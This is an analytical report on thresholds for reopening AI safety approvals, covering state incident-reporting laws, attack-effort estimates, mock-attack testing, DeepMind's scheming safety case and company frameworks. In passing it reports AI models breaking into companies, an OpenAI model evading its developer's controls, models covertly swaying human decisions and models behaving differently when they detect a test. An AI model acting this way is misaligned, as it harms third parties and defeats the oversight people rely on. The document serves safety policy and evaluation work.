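Users notice some kinds of failure but miss others. They can see that an agent has deleted their files, but they usually can't see that a confident answer contradicts the model's own reasoning. OpenAI's grader identified the 322 cases per 100,000 by looking for that contradiction. Someone who gets real help with a weapon won't report it.

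Developers' own tests don't fill all of these gaps. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of an earlier decline in Claude's quality, which came from three bugs that appeared around the same time. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially unreported ones. These rules protect users, but they also make the count of failures depend more on complaints.

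Developers can find more failures from how users respond to the model. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI describes using reasoning models to detect and diagnose misbehaviour from users' responses in a conversation. For example, a user who writes "that's not what the file says" has flagged an error without filing a report. This method should find many more of the failures that users notice, but it can't help much with those they don't.

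### What state laws make developers report

Three US states have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define in nearly the same way. The term covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

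| Law | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovering it | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or having good reason to believe so | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | Every year from 2028, for large developers |

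If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. In New York and Illinois, the 24 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so delaying confirmation doesn't extend the deadline. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts from discovery, which leaves more room to argue about when the period began.

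These are first-occurrence rules, since one qualifying incident is enough, but they apply only to extreme events. None of the laws requires a developer to count ordinary failures or publish a failure rate. The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 apparently would not qualify, because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the models weren't deceiving their developer. OpenAI's long-running model comes closer, since it evaded its developer's controls in internal use. That would qualify only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge that.

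The California and New York laws do not require a developer to reopen its safety case after an incident, and neither do Illinois's provisions on frameworks, audits and incident reports. The closest equivalent is a duty to publish a new transparency report when deploying a substantially modified model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. After a serious incident with an unchanged model, the developer must report to the state, but it decides what happens to the approval.

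The safety frameworks are a less direct route. Each law requires large developers to describe any criteria that trigger updates to their framework, review the framework every year, and follow it. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Under the Illinois law, fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A developer could therefore be fined for ignoring a reopening threshold in its framework, but the laws don't require it to include one. The Illinois audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether the model is still safe enough to use.

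The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office that enforces the RAISE Act consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happens after a critical safety incident. The office could use that power to ask developers which parts of their safety case they re-examined and what they concluded.

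## Thresholds that do not wait for a count

A threshold that counts failures can't trip until something has gone wrong, even if it is set at one failure. A developer can also reopen an approval because a failure has become easier to cause, the model behaves badly in a realistic test, a reason for the approval no longer holds, or too much has changed since it was granted. Other industries used versions of all of these triggers before AI developers did.

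### The falling price of an attack

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 1995, and for years web browsers relied on it when checking that a site was genuine. The check is sound only if nobody can make two different files with the same fingerprint, which cryptographers call a collision. A forger who could make one might get an authority to sign a harmless file and then move the signature to a harmful one.

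Finding a SHA-1 collision by trying files at random takes about 2⁸⁰ computations. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published a method that needed about 2⁶⁹, roughly 2,000 times fewer. The attack was still impractical, but the next year NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010, a deadline it later extended to 2013. In 2012 Jesse Walker of Intel estimated that a collision would cost about $2.8 million, falling to $700,000 by 2015 and $43,000 by 2021 as computing got cheaper. Google's Chrome browser stopped trusting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, a month before researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first collision.

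With no known forgeries to count, NIST and the browser makers acted on an estimate of what a forgery would cost. Because that cost fell fairly predictably, they could set dates years ahead.

A published attack gives only an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, which is a weakness of attack-effort thresholds. Researchers published collisions for MD5, an older hash function, in 2004 and used one to forge a web certificate authority in 2008, but Microsoft still had a licensing service that accepted MD5 signatures. In 2012 security companies discovered Flame, spyware that had used an unpublished variant of the collision attack to pass itself off as a Microsoft update. An attack-effort threshold therefore needs a wide safety margin, and someone has to act when it is crossed.

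### Weaknesses that AI models found

In December 2026, governments and companies reopened their plans for much of today's cryptography for similar reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that each company's tests of unreleased models had turned up flaws in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. No amount of ordinary use could have revealed them, because they show up only when someone tries to break the mathematics.

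The US government had already acted on the companies' reports. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA and two other federal bodies added that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. A cryptographer quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) called such a warning "quite rare". Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. The finding about attack effort therefore shortened the deadlines, but the old methods stayed in use in the meantime.

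Outsiders can't check this estimate the way they could check the price of a SHA-1 collision, because the companies are withholding their methods and the NSA didn't name the affected systems. They have a good reason for the secrecy, since publishing an attack immediately makes it easier for others to carry out. But a hospital or bank deciding how much to spend on switching has to trust the agencies and the two companies.

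In the same week, Anthropic published separate research on two of the replacement standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the method doesn't break either standard in practice, but that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. The NSA kept recommending the switch. A finding can reduce the safety margin without crossing the threshold, and whether that matters depends partly on how fast people can replace the system. Otto, describing the NSA's advice, stresses that the ability to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength. A developer that can withdraw a model in an hour can accept a smaller margin than one whose model weights anyone may download.

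### A safety case measured in attackers' time

For an AI model, the natural measure of effort is the time someone needs to get around its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could use that time to estimate risk and act before the estimate passes a set limit. It covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

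The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. A red team, people hired to attack the safeguards, tries to get useful answers to them. For each red teamer, the developer records how many requests the model has fulfilled after each amount of time spent on evasion. Red teamers who would have been banned keep their accounts so that their work isn't interrupted. The developer instead adds time to their record, based on a separate test of how long it takes to get a new account.

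A formula then converts time into risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of succeeding after time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model available and subtracts the risk if the model didn't exist. (The formula printed for the second case uses the success curve for the unprotected model, which looks like a slip.)

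Safeguards change p(t) by adding delay. If someone would make r requests in r/Q days with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes E(r) days, reaching the same chance of success takes r/Q + E(r) days.

Suppose 40 novices start an attempt each year and each needs 100 dangerous answers, at five a day. Anyone who gets all 100 has a 1% chance of causing the harm, and nobody succeeds without the model.

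| | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 50% | 0.2 |
| Evasion takes 100 extra days | 120 | 2% | 0.008 |
| Evasion takes 40 extra days | 60 | 10% | 0.04 |

With a limit of 0.02 successes a year, the developer could release the model when evasion takes 100 days, and would have to act before that time fell to 40 days. This threshold can be crossed before any harm occurs, and a failed defence changes the estimate straight away.

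The developer keeps the red team working after release. Its members can search the internet and buy jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) on black markets. The developer would also buy them itself if the price fell to what a novice might pay. That price is probably the closest AI equivalent of Walker's forecast for SHA-1.

When risk is heading for the limit, the hypothetical developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To see whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request. In their example the risk took three months to reach the limit, because novices need time to carry out an attempt. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and it would be far too long for a harm that takes days.

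Most of the inputs are guesses, because nobody has good data on how many people attempt such things or how long they persist. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They expect developers to choose cautious values, but warn that too much caution produces false alarms. Their simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, though it might well attract people who would never have started. In the example above, a public universal jailbreak that tripled the number of attempts would raise expected successes to 0.6 a year, thirty times the limit.

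Attackers also share what they find. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes an average of 1,000 hours to find. Twenty red teamers working 40 hours each put in 800 hours and have a 45% chance of finding nothing. If 50,000 curious users each spend an hour searching after release, they will make about 50 discoveries, and one posted online cuts everyone's effort to minutes. The red team's hours per person are therefore a poor measure of protection. Buying jailbreaks and watching for leaks partly compensate, but only after someone outside has found one.

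### Mock attacks against a defined threat

A high conditional failure rate in a realistic test can also reopen an approval. Nuclear security works this way because no armed group has ever stormed an American reactor, so the number of attacks doesn't show how good the guards are. The law requires the NRC to stage mock attacks at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. A trained team with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach and destroy enough equipment to damage the reactor core. If the attackers expose a serious weakness, the plant must put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave.

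The NRC judges the guards against the design-basis threat, a description of the attackers a plant must be able to stop, including their numbers, weapons and possible help from an insider. Much of it is secret. A plant doesn't have to withstand an attack by a foreign military, so showing that an army could overrun the guards would not count as a failure. If an attack falls within the defined threat, the NRC doesn't need to know how likely it is.

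An AI developer could write down a comparable set of conditions, such as an agent with internet access that works for up to 30 hours on a task it can't finish within its permissions. Because the tester creates these rare conditions, 30 runs are enough, and the threshold might be seven or more severely harmful runs. A model whose true rate of severely harmful runs is 10% would reach that threshold less than 3% of the time. At a true rate of 30% it would do so 84% of the time, and at 50% almost always.

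In Anthropic's replica of the hacking incidents, Claude Mythos 5 would have tripped this threshold almost every time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 usually would have. Claude Sonnet 5 would not have tripped it about 94% of the time.

A mock attack can easily be too weak or too artificial. In 2003 the US Government Accountability Office found the NRC's exercises unrealistic because plants had up to a year's notice and some used more guards than on a normal day. AI models can also detect an exercise and change their behaviour, and the developer usually writes the scenario its own model has to pass. Someone else should choose at least the date and some of the scenarios. The scenarios also have to change, or a developer will train the model on last year's exercise.

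The definition of the threat can also be skewed. In 2006 the same auditors examined how the NRC had revised its design-basis threat after September 11. The NRC had dropped some weapons from the draft after the nuclear industry objected, which made it appear that the agency had considered what plants could afford to defend against. An AI developer that defines its own threat has at least as strong a reason to leave out the situations its model handles badly.

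### A premise that stops being true

Google DeepMind's scheming safety case rests on the premises that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. A developer can reopen an approval when such a premise fails, even if the model has done nothing wrong.

If a later version gained awareness, the conclusion would still hold as long as the model lacked stealth. But the developer would have lost its margin of safety, so a sensible rule would start a review once the model gained either ability. The first premise has no such backup. If severe harm requires neither stealth nor awareness, the model's test results don't support the conclusion, however poor they are.

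DeepMind argued that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, on the premise that people under normal oversight can't cause it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* disputes that premise with two accidents. One was the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. In the other, in 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything in either case, because ordinary checks let a bad change through. Only the CrowdStrike outage clearly meets the paper's definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion, but one counterexample is enough to refute the premise.

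The reviewers also found the test results weaker than they looked. They judged that two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support for DeepMind's claim and two gave weak evidence against it. In one of the tests that gave evidence against the claim, models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate support for the claim that Gemini does poorly on these tests, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities in use.

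DeepMind limited its case to the model's immediate successors within four months, without tying that to anything measurable. The reviewers proposed that a safety case list the events that require a fresh assessment:

- an update to the model
- a jump in ability found by continuing tests
- a change in where or how people use the model
- new information about threats

They also wanted the developer to use near misses to update the case, and to state which model versions, uses and levels of ability the case covers. With such a list, an outsider could point to an event and ask why the developer hadn't reviewed the approval.

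A premise has to be precise before anyone can show that it has failed. DeepMind's paper didn't define severe harm, so a developer could always reply that a given event was not severe enough. Stealth is especially hard to test for, because a model that became good enough at hiding its actions would also defeat the tests for hiding. The reviewers noted that DeepMind had no way of telling when its tests had been defeated in this way. Setting the threshold well below the dangerous level helps, provided that the ability grows gradually enough for a test to catch it before it becomes dangerous.

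Checking premises takes skilled people. Six reviewers worked about a day a week for three months on this one case, or four person-months, and had little contact with DeepMind.

### A change, a related finding or a date

Under the simplest threshold, which needs no judgement about risk, the approval reopens when the developer changes the weights, connects the model to new tools or discovers a new ability, or when a set time has passed. The external reviewers judged that the lack of assured change control was enough by itself to undermine DeepMind's case.

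A rule like this has to specify which changes count and what baseline they are measured against. Suppose a developer re-examines a model when its score on a test of hacking ability rises by 10% or more. If the developer compared each version with the one before, five updates that each raised the score by 8% would never trigger the rule, even though together they would raise it by 47%. The developer therefore has to compare each version with the one examined in the safety case.

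Lee and colleagues describe unannounced model updates, so a hospital that relies on someone else's model can't apply a change threshold unless the developer tells it about every new version.

Models from one developer share training methods and data, so a flaw found in one may well exist in the others. The FAA issues directives for a whole type design for the same reason. The inference is weaker for related models than for copies with identical weights, so the right response is usually to run the same test on them. In the UK's replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 was not the only model that often attacked, which is reason enough to test other companies' models too.

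Expiry dates catch changes that nobody has listed, such as new attack methods and new kinds of users. British nuclear sites usually review their safety cases every ten years, but an interval of a few months would suit AI models better. These reviews can become routine, with the developer rerunning the old tests and copying out the old conclusion. Also, if a serious fault appears the day after a review, an expiry date alone would leave it in place until the next review.

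### What the companies and the EU have written down

Companies often revise their safety frameworks, and a new version may drop an earlier promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. During that work, in February 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of its policy, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic published its reasons at length. The new version also introduced public risk reports every three to six months.

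The table compares the frameworks as they stood when the scorers examined them with the EU's Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025.

| | Attack effort | High rate in a realistic test | Broken premise | Change or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Realistic attackers must be highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | No figure | Specify in advance what evidence would show that risk is acceptable, and review it | New tests after a set time or a set growth in computing |
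| OpenAI | Resistance to jailbreaks is a goal | No figure | No specific trigger | New assessment if deployment changes make the old one inapplicable |
| Google DeepMind | Reviews how well safeguards work | No figure | Update the safety case if monitoring makes it seem necessary | Retesting at intervals |
| EU Code of Practice | Safeguards must withstand attack | No figure, but serious incidents and near misses count | Update the report if its reasoning is materially undermined | New abilities, tools or uses, and usually every six months for the most capable models |

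The Code comes closest to covering all four, partly because it lists events that call for an updated report, including an incident in a similar model. The developer must update the report before releasing a deliberate change. The six-month rule has exceptions, for example when nothing material has changed or a more capable model is about to replace this one. But the developer decides whether its own reasoning has been "materially" undermined, and the Code doesn't specify how much easier an attack has to become to require an update.

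None of the twelve companies set a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The scorers found that most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for tracking outside changes in risk, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper jailbreaks. An attack-effort threshold depends on that information. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without such safeguards, so one company's lapse could change another's threshold.

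Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind got 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could remove much of the vagueness without waiting for better science. The scores measure what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less than that.

### If every model can be made to misbehave

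The main objection to these thresholds is that models would keep crossing them. In 2023 Yotam Wolf and colleagues at the Hebrew University proved, for a simplified description of how language models work, that if a model has any chance at all of behaving in some way, some inputs will bring that behaviour out, and longer inputs can make it more likely. Similarly, models that nearly always refuse a harmful request on a single try will often comply within 10,000 tries. A tester with enough time will find something wrong with every model, including any replacement, so reopening the approval after each finding would carry no information.

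The objection is right about a threshold based only on whether a failure is possible. Every safe can be opened, too, so manufacturers sell safes rated by how many minutes the door withstands an expert with power tools. A buyer needs the safe to hold out only until the police arrive. Developers could narrow an AI threshold in four ways.

Under a severity threshold, rude answers and wrong dates wouldn't count, but real help with a biological weapon would. This removes most findings, but severe cases will still turn up, because a general-purpose model with dangerous knowledge can probably be made to reveal some of it. Severity is also hard to judge from a transcript. An answer that looks alarming may contain only textbook material, while one that looks dull may supply the one step an attacker was missing.

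A failure that takes an expert 500 hours to bring out is less worrying than one that takes a beginner ten minutes, so a developer can set a limit between the two and review the approval when the effort needed falls to it. If the effort is now 1,600 hours and halves every six months, it will reach a limit of 200 hours in a year and a half, which lets the developer plan the review. This estimate fails if someone publishes the attack, because what took the discoverer 500 hours may then take everybody else ten minutes. AI agents that search for jailbreaks could also make expert time a poor measure of difficulty. Effort hardly applies to a model that can fail without an attacker; for example, nobody was trying to make Claude break into real companies.

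**Realism.** The developer could ignore failures in situations that would never occur, but these are hard to identify in advance. Before 2026, few people would have thought it realistic for a model to spend 30 hours attacking a switched-off target through an internet connection that wasn't supposed to exist. If the developer judges realism after seeing the result, it can dismiss any embarrassing finding as contrived. Having outside experts rate the scenario before anyone runs it would remove that temptation, but it wouldn't help them foresee strange situations.

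A failure matters less if another safeguard, such as a filter on the model's output, would stop the harm. The relevant figure is the chance that the other safeguards fail when the model has failed, which may be much higher than their average failure rate. Users of downloadable models can remove most safeguards, so this argument is mainly available to developers that run the model on their own servers.

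Together the four tests could reduce a thousand findings a year to a handful, but their errors compound. If each test wrongly discards one serious finding in five, independently of the others, only about 41% of the serious findings will survive all four. This is a good reason to use some of the tests only to decide how urgent a review is, not whether to hold one. A severe failure that takes ten minutes to trigger deserves a look even if the scenario seems odd.

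The objection also assumes that reopening an approval means suspending it, but the developer Clymer and colleagues describe re-examines its safety case continuously and restricts access only in extreme circumstances. A review can end with the model staying in use unchanged. Fifty reviews a year at four person-months each would occupy about 17 people, which the largest developers could easily afford. Outside reviewers would find this workload harder to handle because there are far fewer of them. The greater risk is that reviewers may become less careful after many reviews in a row that lead to no change.
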